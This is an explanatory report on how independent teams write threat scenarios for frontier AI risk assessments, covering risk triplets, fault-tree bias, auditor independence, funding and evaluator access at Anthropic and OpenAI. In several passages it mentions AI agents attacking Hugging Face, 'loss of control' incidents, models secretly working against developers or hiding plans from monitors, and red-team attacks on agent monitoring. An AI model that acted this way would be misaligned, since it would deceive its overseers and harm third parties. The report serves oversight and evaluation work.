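# Independent red teams that write threat scenarios for frontier AI risk assessments

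## What independent scenario teams do in an AI risk assessment

An independent scenario team writes scenarios in which an AI model could lead to serious harm, and works outside the control of the model's developer. The scenarios contribute to a risk assessment, which a company carries out before deciding whether to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and with which safeguards. Companies mostly assess their own models. They choose which harms to consider, test for the abilities those harms would require, and estimate how much risk remains.

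Independent scenario teams write scenarios, which are chains of events that lead from a hazard, such as a capability of the model, to a concrete harm. A full scenario names an actor or a cause, the steps in between and the consequences, so it is more specific than a general worry that AI could help hackers. For example, a ransomware gang with two competent programmers might rent access to a coding model, use it to find a flaw in the billing software that several hundred clinics share, and shut the clinics down for a week. An assessor can test whether the model finds flaws of that sort, ask how many such gangs exist, and check whether the developer's monitoring would flag the account. If nobody writes a harm down, nobody tests for it, estimates its probability or designs a safeguard against it, and the final risk estimate is calculated as if the harm could not happen.

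### Risk as a list of triplets

That last claim follows from the usual definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, took most of their examples from nuclear power, and they reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer fills one line of a table, a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of lines:

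R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence", because it treats a frequent small accident and a rare catastrophe as the same thing. They preferred a curve. For each level of damage x, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad:

P(x) = sum of pᵢ over all i with xᵢ ≥ x

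Removing scenario k from the table lowers the curve by pₖ at every level of damage up to xₖ. The curve would change in the same way if the analyst kept the scenario but gave it a probability of zero.

Leaving out one scenario can hide the most severe risk, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a model can go wrong in three mutually exclusive ways in a year: a 1 in 100 chance of 10 deaths, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 2,000 chance of 10,000 deaths. The chance of at least 10 deaths is 1.15%. Without the third scenario, the estimate is 1.10%, and few reviewers would notice the difference. But the estimated chance of 10,000 deaths falls from 1 in 2,000 to zero, and a release decision is likely to depend on the risk of the largest losses of life.

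Critics had already raised this problem with the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 estimate of accident risks at nuclear power plants. They argued that a finite list of scenarios can't cover the infinite number of things that could happen, so the analysis deserves no trust however careful it is. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that any list is finite, but made two replies. One was that every alternative to building reactors also needs a risk analysis with the same gap, so the gap can't favour one option over another. This works if the gaps affect every option equally. There is less reason to expect that when the company that hopes to release a model also writes the list of what could go wrong if it does.

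Their other reply was to add an "other" category to the table for every scenario nobody has thought of, and to give it a probability like any other line. The fact that none of these scenarios has happened yet is always available as evidence, since any that had happened would be listed by name. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, determines how much this fact should change the probability.

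A record free of unlisted accidents should count for little when assessing a frontier model. If such accidents happened at a steady rate of one per hundred years of operation, the odds of a thousand reactor-years without one would be about 1 in 22,000, so a record that long nearly rules the rate out. At the same rate, three years without one would happen 97% of the time, so a three-year record for a family of AI models gives an assessor almost no information. The next model may also have abilities that the record never covered. The number in the "other" line then depends mostly on judgement, and psychologists have measured how good that judgement is.

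### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people's estimates change with the shape of such a tree, using the example of a car that does not start. The figures here come from a later account of the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

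One group of students saw a tree of reasons a car won't start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Two other groups saw the tree with three of the named branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by a car that won't start belong to each branch. The instructions warned them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". A student who noticed the missing branches would have added the whole share for those branches to "All Other Problems". The researchers then repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

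| Who saw the cut tree | Branches removed | Share that "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The third column covers the 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full tree. It shows the sum of what they gave to the removed branches and to "other".

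Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "other". When branches worth 39 percentage points were removed, "other" gained only about 6 of those points. The rest went to the remaining branches, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because on the same cut tree the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same error, found that people who knew more about the domain were less biased but still did not adjust fully. In a second study, the original team also found that people with a cut tree thought starting failures were less likely overall, so a missing branch lowers the estimated total as well as distorting the shares.

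The groups were small and their answers had no consequences. The cause is also in some dispute. Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*: availability (people do not think of causes they cannot see), ambiguity (it is unclear which causes belong under which branch) and credibility (people trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters). Any of the three could affect a company board or a regulator reviewing a developer's risk assessment. Like the students, they are reviewing a list that someone else drew up, and their feeling that it looks complete is poor evidence that it is.

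People know different things, which is why it helps to ask someone else about a risk. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles whose enemies had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If someone had asked him whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said "of course not", because he didn't know about the snake.

### Attacking a system and challenging an analysis

Scenario teams are a kind of red team, a term that causes confusion because it describes two different jobs. In AI, red teaming usually means attacking a system. For example, testers prompt a chatbot until it gives instructions it should refuse, then give the developer a log of the flaws they found. The other job is to challenge the analysis in a plan or assessment by identifying assumptions that do not hold or possibilities the analysts left out.

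*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the history of two red-team jobs, questioning plans and attacking systems. The colour in the name comes from a Prussian war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. After the 1973 Yom Kippur War took Israel by surprise, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. The US Department of Defense created formal red teams after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth later taught officers to question the assumptions in a plan. The attacking job developed separately in computer security, where the National Security Agency began sending teams to attack its own classified systems in the 1980s.

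The paper criticizes AI companies for adopting the attack part of red teaming but dropping most of the questioning. It argues that red teaming should start before anyone builds anything, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all, because testing a finished model comes too late for that. The paper relies on examples rather than a survey of companies, so it doesn't show how heavily they favor attack over questioning. The distinction is still sound, because an attack team may run every test on its list without asking whether those are the right tests.

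Majumdar and colleagues propose red teams at seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. Technical staff, lawyers, ethicists and others would work together to improve the product. A developer can do that in-house, but an independent scenario team questions the system from outside and has no obligation to improve the product.

### How developers find scenarios now

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), AI companies have widely adopted threat modelling (working out who might misuse a model and by what steps) and taxonomies that sort risks into types. Many describe their approach in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for managing severe risks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and note that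 most risk management of this kind remains voluntary.

The closest public reading of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification was 16 out of 100. Every company scored between 0 and 10 on open-ended red teaming, their term for a process that looks for risks not yet on the company's list. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might turn up something new, and NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks", but no framework went further. No company scored above 10 on feeding red-team findings back into its risk models, either.

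Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. One of Meta's scenarios describes a model that, without human help, breaks into a fully patched corporate network that follows best practice, finds the sensitive data, and steals it or holds it for ransom. An assessment that used only this scenario would clear a model that fails against such a network but could successfully attack clinics that share billing software. An independent team might well have added a scenario about such clinics.

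Outside checks of risk models are rarer still. Stelling and colleagues found a single reference to third-party validation, in Anthropic's framework, and it covered only protection of the model against theft. No framework mentioned such validation for misuse or loss of control, the main subjects of these assessments. Most companies also gave little reason for leaving out whole areas of risk. Cohere did explain that it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because the research on them was immature, "often lacking clear theoretical threat models". This reasoning is close to circular, because scenario writers are the people who produce threat models.

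These scores measure what companies commit to in their published frameworks. A company may do more or less than it publishes, and outsiders cannot check what is unpublished. SaferAI itself helped write G42's framework. The sample includes Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so the scores describe the frameworks of that period.

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a provider can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code leaves the appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail to judgement,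 but the provider's risk modelling must build on them. The Code has separate rules on independent external evaluators, who test models, but it does not require anyone outside the company to write scenarios.

### The exercise from start to finish

A full exercise with independent teams has six steps.

1. Appoint. Someone other than the developer chooses one or more teams and arranges their pay. The aim is structural independence, which depends on who appoints, pays, informs and can dismiss or silence a team, however honest its members are. It guards against capture, the drift of a team's judgement towards the interests or assumptions of the company it examines.

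2. Give access. The teams need to know what the model can do and how its safeguards work, and both sides need terms on what stays confidential and what the teams may publish. In some arrangements an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for months with access close to an employee's, supplies part of this knowledge.

3. Write. In a blind round each team drafts its scenarios before it sees the developer's. The fault-tree results are the reason for this order, since people who have studied someone else's tree tend to think in its branches. An informed round follows, with the developer's scenarios, test results and safeguards on the table.

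4. Merge. The lists become one scenario set. Scenarios that two or more teams found separately form the overlap; a single-team scenario is one that only one team found. From the size of the overlap a statistician can attempt a capture–recapture estimate of how many scenarios every team missed. The method comes from counting wild animals and has nothing to do with capture in the first step.

5. Weigh. Each scenario gets a probability and a measure of its consequences, which completes the triplet. Teams will disagree about the probabilities, so the exercise needs a pooling rule, a formula that turns several numbers into one.

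6. Answer. The developer replies to every scenario in the set: it tests for it, adds a safeguard, accepts the risk or rejects the scenario with reasons. A disposition record logs each decision, who took it and why. Where the developer makes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, the argument has to deal with these scenarios before anyone signs the release.

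## Appointing and paying the teams

A scenario team can please a developer without lying, by leaving a scenario out or writing it too vaguely to test. Readers of the finished list cannot tell whether the team gave in to pressure or never thought of the scenario. Whoever commissions the work therefore has to deal with the pressure before the work starts, by deciding who selects the team, who pays it and how, how long it serves, and what other ties its members may have to the developer.

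*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations. The same few outside evaluators test models for several developers, and some developers fund the evaluators that test their models. The outside evaluators get their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it counted tests rather than scenarios, but anyone looking for scenario writers today would probably start with the same organisations.

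### Gujarat's environmental auditors

Some of the best evidence on how these terms change an outsider's work comes from factories. In Gujarat, a state in western India, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this for about half of 473 plants, picked at random, in a two-year experiment with the regulator. At those plants:

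- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a flat fee from a central pool;
- other technicians went back and repeated a random sample of the readings;
- in the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how well the readings matched the repeat checks.

Among the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not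 depend on finding more honest people.

Two of these rules carry over easily to scenario writing: a regulator can draw teams by lot, and the teams can be paid from a central pool. The repeat checks are harder to copy. A second technician can put a probe into the same chimney, but nobody can measure how many scenarios a complete list should contain. This matters because every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the checks from that of the pool. Random assignment and central payment remove a team's reason to please the developer, but they don't give it a reason to work hard.

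A commissioner can use rough substitutes for the repeat checks. One is to give a second team the same brief and compare the lists, although the lists may differ because of what the teams know rather than how hard they tried. Another is to check whether a team writes a scenario that resembles an incident the developer has recorded but not yet made public. If the team did not know about the incident, the resemblance is some evidence of skill. Neither check is precise enough to set pay, and a team that earned a bonus for matching known incidents would write about the kinds of accident that have already happened.

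### Who selects the teams

A developer that selects its own team can bias the scenarios without pressuring anyone, by picking people whose worries it already has answers to. If the company has spent two years building tests for models that deceive their overseers, a team known for its work on deception will mostly write scenarios that those tests cover, even if everyone involved is sincere.

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) notes that experts see this as a threat to the reviewers' independence. In November 2026, OpenAI named four research labs that evaluate AI models as its outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In many cases it also approves each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look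 independent at all* (2026), though the magazine is not neutral because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A developer can have fair reasons to object to a person, such as a failed security check or a job at a competitor. The contract can list those reasons, require the developer to put any objection in writing, and let the commissioner choose the replacement.

New laws can still leave the choice of auditor to developers. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission third-party audits of their compliance from 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). The plants in Gujarat also commissioned their own auditors before the experiment. Licensing is another approach. CNBC (2026) reports that California has adopted a framework for "independent verification organizations", and that a bill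 in Congress would have the government license such bodies to test AI companies. A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it helps less with independence if the developer can still choose among the licence holders, as Gujarat's plants could choose among auditors approved by the regulator.

A lottery works better if the commissioner first excludes every team with a serious conflict of interest. If a developer insists on choosing, it could choose one team while a regulator or a university chooses another. The teams would write their scenarios without seeing each other's, and a reviewer could at least ask about any large difference between the two lists.

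### Who pays, and how the fee works

Direct payment by the developer creates a bias even when the fee is fixed, because the team wants to be hired again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" A scenario writer with that worry can write severe scenarios about dangers the developer already discusses in public and omit scenarios that would delay a launch.

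Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that the leading developers pay into a common fund, and that the fund, rather than any company, select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million based on the figures they used for the top companies ($19 billion to $100 billion a year). An independent non-profit would run the fund and decide who qualifies as an assessor, and assessors could report interference through a protected channel.

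The sums look sufficient for scenario writing, which is cheap compared with testing. A team of six working for four months would cost $720,000 at an assumed, and generous, rate of $30,000 per person-month. A single $10 million contribution would pay for thirteen such teams. Full-time evaluation inside a company costs much more. METR alone announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

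The proposal has weak points. Contributions would be voluntary at first, so a company that dislikes the results could leave. The fund would also keep a list of approved methods, which could push every team towards working the same way. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to provide the first money and bring the founding members together. Teams would then not be tied to a single company, but the industry would still have a say in how the fund begins.

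Philanthropic funding lets a team avoid taking developers' money, but the team may still have other ties to developers and depend on them for access to their models. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies or their executives. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that its free use of AI products and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

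A flat fee agreed in advance does the least harm, whoever pays it. Payment per scenario would produce long lists of near-duplicates. A bonus for scenarios that the developer accepts would reward the team for guessing what the developer wants to hear. A bonus for novelty would encourage far-fetched plots. The last instalment should be due when the team delivers its list, whether or not the developer likes the list or releases the model.

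### How long a team serves

A team that stays for only a few days does not learn how the model and its safeguards work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi (2026).

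Members of a team that stays for years make friends at the company, pick up its vocabulary, and come to share its confidence that its monitoring would catch certain threats. Scenarios in which the monitoring fails then begin to seem not worth writing. Koivula and Tlaie recommend replacing assessors after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for the auditors of listed companies.

Rotation needs enough teams, and Andrew Freedman of the policy non-profit Fathom told NPR that he estimates the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. The supply of available teams could shrink further. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in October 2026 developers and evaluators were discussing a rule against embedding an evaluator at two labs at the same time, to stop trade secrets from reaching rivals. Such a rule would weaken independence, because an evaluator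 with only one possible client at a time has more to lose from a quarrel with that client.

Staffing the two rounds of scenario writing differently can avoid some of this. New people can write the blind round for each assessment, since it requires little inside knowledge, while longer-serving evaluators join for the informed round, where knowing the company helps. Contracts for both groups should fix the length of service at the start and leave renewal to the commissioner, because a developer that can renew or end a contract every few months can influence the scenarios without mentioning them.

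### Other business with the developer

A red team's other business can create a conflict of interest, as happened at US nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the plants' guards with staged attacks. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the country's nuclear plants. At those plants, a successful mock attack could embarrass the company's own guards and put its contract at risk. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that year that the arrangement raised questions about the attackers' independence. The Commission answered that its own staff planned and judged the exercises.

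The accountability office objected to the arrangement, though it did not catch an attacker holding back. There was cause for suspicion, because in January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general had reported that some Wackenhut guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, saw computer simulations of the attacks before a 2003 exercise. In 2005 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to mitigate conflicts of interest in its exercises.

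The case also shows a risk in pooled arrangements. The trade association picked Wackenhut on behalf of all the plants, and Wackenhut had contracts across the industry. A pooled AI fund would need a rule against picking a company with contracts across the AI industry.

AI evaluators proposed such a rule for themselves in an open letter of 18 September 2026, which more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed. They called for evaluators who work inside AI companies to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment or other reward depends on its findings.

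On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing safeguards. Accenture does not meet the letter's condition on commercial business. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to large firms, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

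Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company chose Accenture partly for its knowledge of how businesses use AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic concedes that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that it remains responsible for its models' safety. It is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work important and urgent, but it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The arrangement is not exclusive, and ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that non-profits, including METR, were discussing pilots with their own funding. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed the conflict of interest.

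Accenture's size is an advantage because it would survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small non-profit with no other clients might not. But size did not keep Arthur Andersen independent. It was one of the largest accounting firms in the world, and it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books. Koivula and Tlaie recall that it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Large contracts for other work can also reward friendly findings, even if their terms don't mention the findings.

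Accenture's consultants have seen how companies connect Claude to payroll systems and customer records, so they could write realistic scenarios about an AI agent that damages a business from inside. The same work gives Accenture a conflict of interest, because those scenarios would make its own service harder to sell. A commissioner can instead have a team with no stake in the business interview the consultants about how companies set these systems up, then write the scenarios and decide which to keep. This also makes the open letter's rule easier to follow strictly, because the commissioner can exclude a firm from the team without losing what it knows.

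### Shares and later jobs

A team member who owns shares in a developer loses money if a scenario delays a profitable release. Many people with the right technical skills used to work for AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually cannot sell their shares until some time has passed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's criteria, set out in October 2026, require evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anyone who can't sell their shares should not take part in that developer's assessment. The same rule should apply to shares in a competitor, because they give the holder a reason to exaggerate.

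The prospect of a job is a less visible influence. A writer who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to seem sensible and easy to work with, and may drop a scenario that would annoy a future boss. The usual remedy is a waiting period, but a contract that bars a person from taking a job may be unenforceable in California, where the largest AI companies have their headquarters. American accounting law avoids this problem by penalising the audit firm instead. Since 2002, an audit firm may not audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. A similar rule for scenario teams would disqualify an organisation from a developer's next assessment if the developer had just hired one of the organisation's writers. The writer could still take the job, and the organisation would have a reason to care who leaves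 and where they go.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some people on one of its projects have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those staff. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before advising the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Disclosure doesn't remove these ties, but it helps readers judge how much to discount a report.

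The shortage of independent experts is less severe for scenario teams than for teams that test models. Testing whether a model hides its intentions requires machine-learning specialists, most of whom have ties to the AI industry. An investigator who has spent ten years on ransomware cases may never have met anyone from an AI company, but can write a good scenario after a briefing on what the model can do.

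### Who belongs on the teams, and how many to appoint

Adding teams helps much less when the teams resemble each other. For example, suppose each team finds half of the scenarios that matter. If every scenario is equally easy to find and the teams work independently, two teams together miss a quarter of the scenarios and four miss about 6%. Now suppose half of the scenarios are familiar to people with a certain training and half are obscure to them. A team with that training finds each familiar scenario 90% of the time and each obscure one 10% of the time. It still finds half overall, but extra teams with the same training add little.

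| Teams | Share missed if all scenarios are equally easy to find | Share missed if the teams have the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 32.8% |

A team with a different background might find the obscure scenarios 90% of the time and the familiar ones 10% of the time. One team of each kind would together miss only 9% of scenarios, far fewer than four teams of the same kind would. Real teams will not complement each other so neatly, but a commissioner with money for one more team should usually spend it on people who read different things from those already appointed. Shared blind spots also distort the estimate of how many scenarios remain unfound.

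OpenAI's four assessors come from similar backgrounds. This suits their first assessments, which concern alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends) and safeguards during training and internal use. But the four labs would make a narrow panel for scenarios about, say, poisoned water supplies. Anthropic's evaluators are more varied, with METR, the biosecurity specialists SecureBio and the business consultants Faculty.

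Each team needs at least one person who understands what current models can do, or its scenarios will be unrealistic. The other members should know the harms and the settings where they happen. For a scenario about clinics that share billing software, the team needs someone who has run a hospital's computers and knows how long the staff can work on paper. Police investigators, insurers and epidemiologists see failures that rarely appear in AI research papers. Members from another country will have read about different accidents.

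Teams with different backgrounds can still produce similar scenarios if they use the same AI tools. The outside researchers who investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below a human's. Scenario teams will be tempted to do the same. If three teams ask the same language model for ideas, they will all miss the threats it leaves out. If the model belongs to the developer under assessment, the developer will also have had some influence on every list. Each team should therefore write its first draft without AI tools and record which ones it uses later.

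At least two teams are needed, so that each team's list of scenarios can be checked against another's and the overlap between them studied. A third team is worth the money if its members are unlike those of the first two.

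## Access, confidentiality and the right to publish

A scenario team that knows little about a model writes implausible scenarios. It might assume that every user can connect the model to a bank account when only a few business customers can, and the developer can use a handful of such mistakes to dismiss the whole list. But the developer has most of the information that would prevent these mistakes, and it decides which documents the team sees and which engineer explains them. A team that learns about account monitoring only from the people who built it will probably write fewer scenarios in which the monitoring fails.

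The need for access can influence a team even when the developer is helpful. METR and Redwood Research, the non-profits that investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. According to Reuters, they also said they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That concern shaped their judgement calls as they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

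Missing information harms scenario writing more than testing. Testers can often rerun a test if they doubt the result, but scenario writers can't check a feature they have never been told about.

### What scenario writers need to know

Writers need some access to the model, because a few days of use show which steps of a plot the model can carry out. They also need test results for versions without safeguards, because anyone who stole the model could remove its safeguards. They can learn the rest from people and documents. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the non-public evidence it received consisted of internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

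A team that knows the details of the safeguards can judge which steps in a scenario the developer would probably catch. The developer's own description is a weak source for this, and outsiders can learn more by attacking the safeguards. METR lists two such exercises from 2026, each three weeks long, on the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both found new vulnerabilities. A scenario team could ask for the results of such exercises instead of repeating them.

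Deployment plans cover who will get the model, which tools it will have, and how the developer will use it internally. A model that only the company's researchers use can't help a ransomware gang unless someone steals it, but it might tamper with the code that trains its successor. A red team that hasn't seen the plans is likely to write scenarios that fit the previous product.

Incident records give the team starting points that are hard to dismiss as far-fetched. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that count is roughly right, a team that relied on news reports would have missed many of them. Even a developer's own records can be incomplete when the team receives them. The Hugging Face investigators planned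 to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

Talking with staff helps a team discover what it should have asked for. "They tell you what you're missing," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For example, an engineer might mention that everyone ignores a certain alert because it goes off forty times a day, which could be more useful to a scenario writer than the alert system's manual.

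### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators some of the access their own staff have. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it wanted evaluators' understanding of its systems to be closer to its own. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* promised the company's four assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

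The details in the table come from these announcements and from accounts by Reuters, Clubic, Mother Jones and thezvi. "General policy" refers to what OpenAI told Reuters in October, before it signed the agreements. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
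| Access | Office, company hardware, and internal systems much as in-house risk teams have; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff; OpenAI can withhold material for security, trade-secret or technical reasons | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models, alignment tests, safety-case documents and approved staff | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
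| Duration | Not reported (six people) | Four months (six people) | Not reported | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Payment | None, under METR's policy | Not reported | None, under METR's policy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
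| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | General policy: confidential information | No public results on internal-only models | General policy: confidential information |
| Veto | None over findings | Remarks by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | General policy: no approval of full reports | General policy: no approval of full reports | General policy: no approval of full reports |
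| Right to state what it could not examine | Can publicly dispute redactions | Yes, including how refusals limit its conclusions | General policy: can disclose major redactions | General policy: can disclose major redactions | General policy: can disclose major redactions |

METR's staff at Anthropic can pursue any line of inquiry within the limits in the table. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI's assessors each start from an agreed scope. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. According to Von Arx, none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

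Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics said the agreements fell short. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. thezvi concludes that the access is nowhere near an employee's, but calls the assessors credible and their investigations valuable.

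Anthropic gives generous terms mainly to METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions, and those in the third also get employee-like access. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. METR depends on Anthropic's invitation, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator and have legal powers.

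Developers have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they got nothing sensitive. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. Most scenarios don't require knowing the architecture, but it would matter for one in which a model hides its plans, because the architecture affects whether monitors can read the model's reasoning.

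### Who controls what the teams publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over publications because they were worried about their trade secrets. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the embedded teams at work. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

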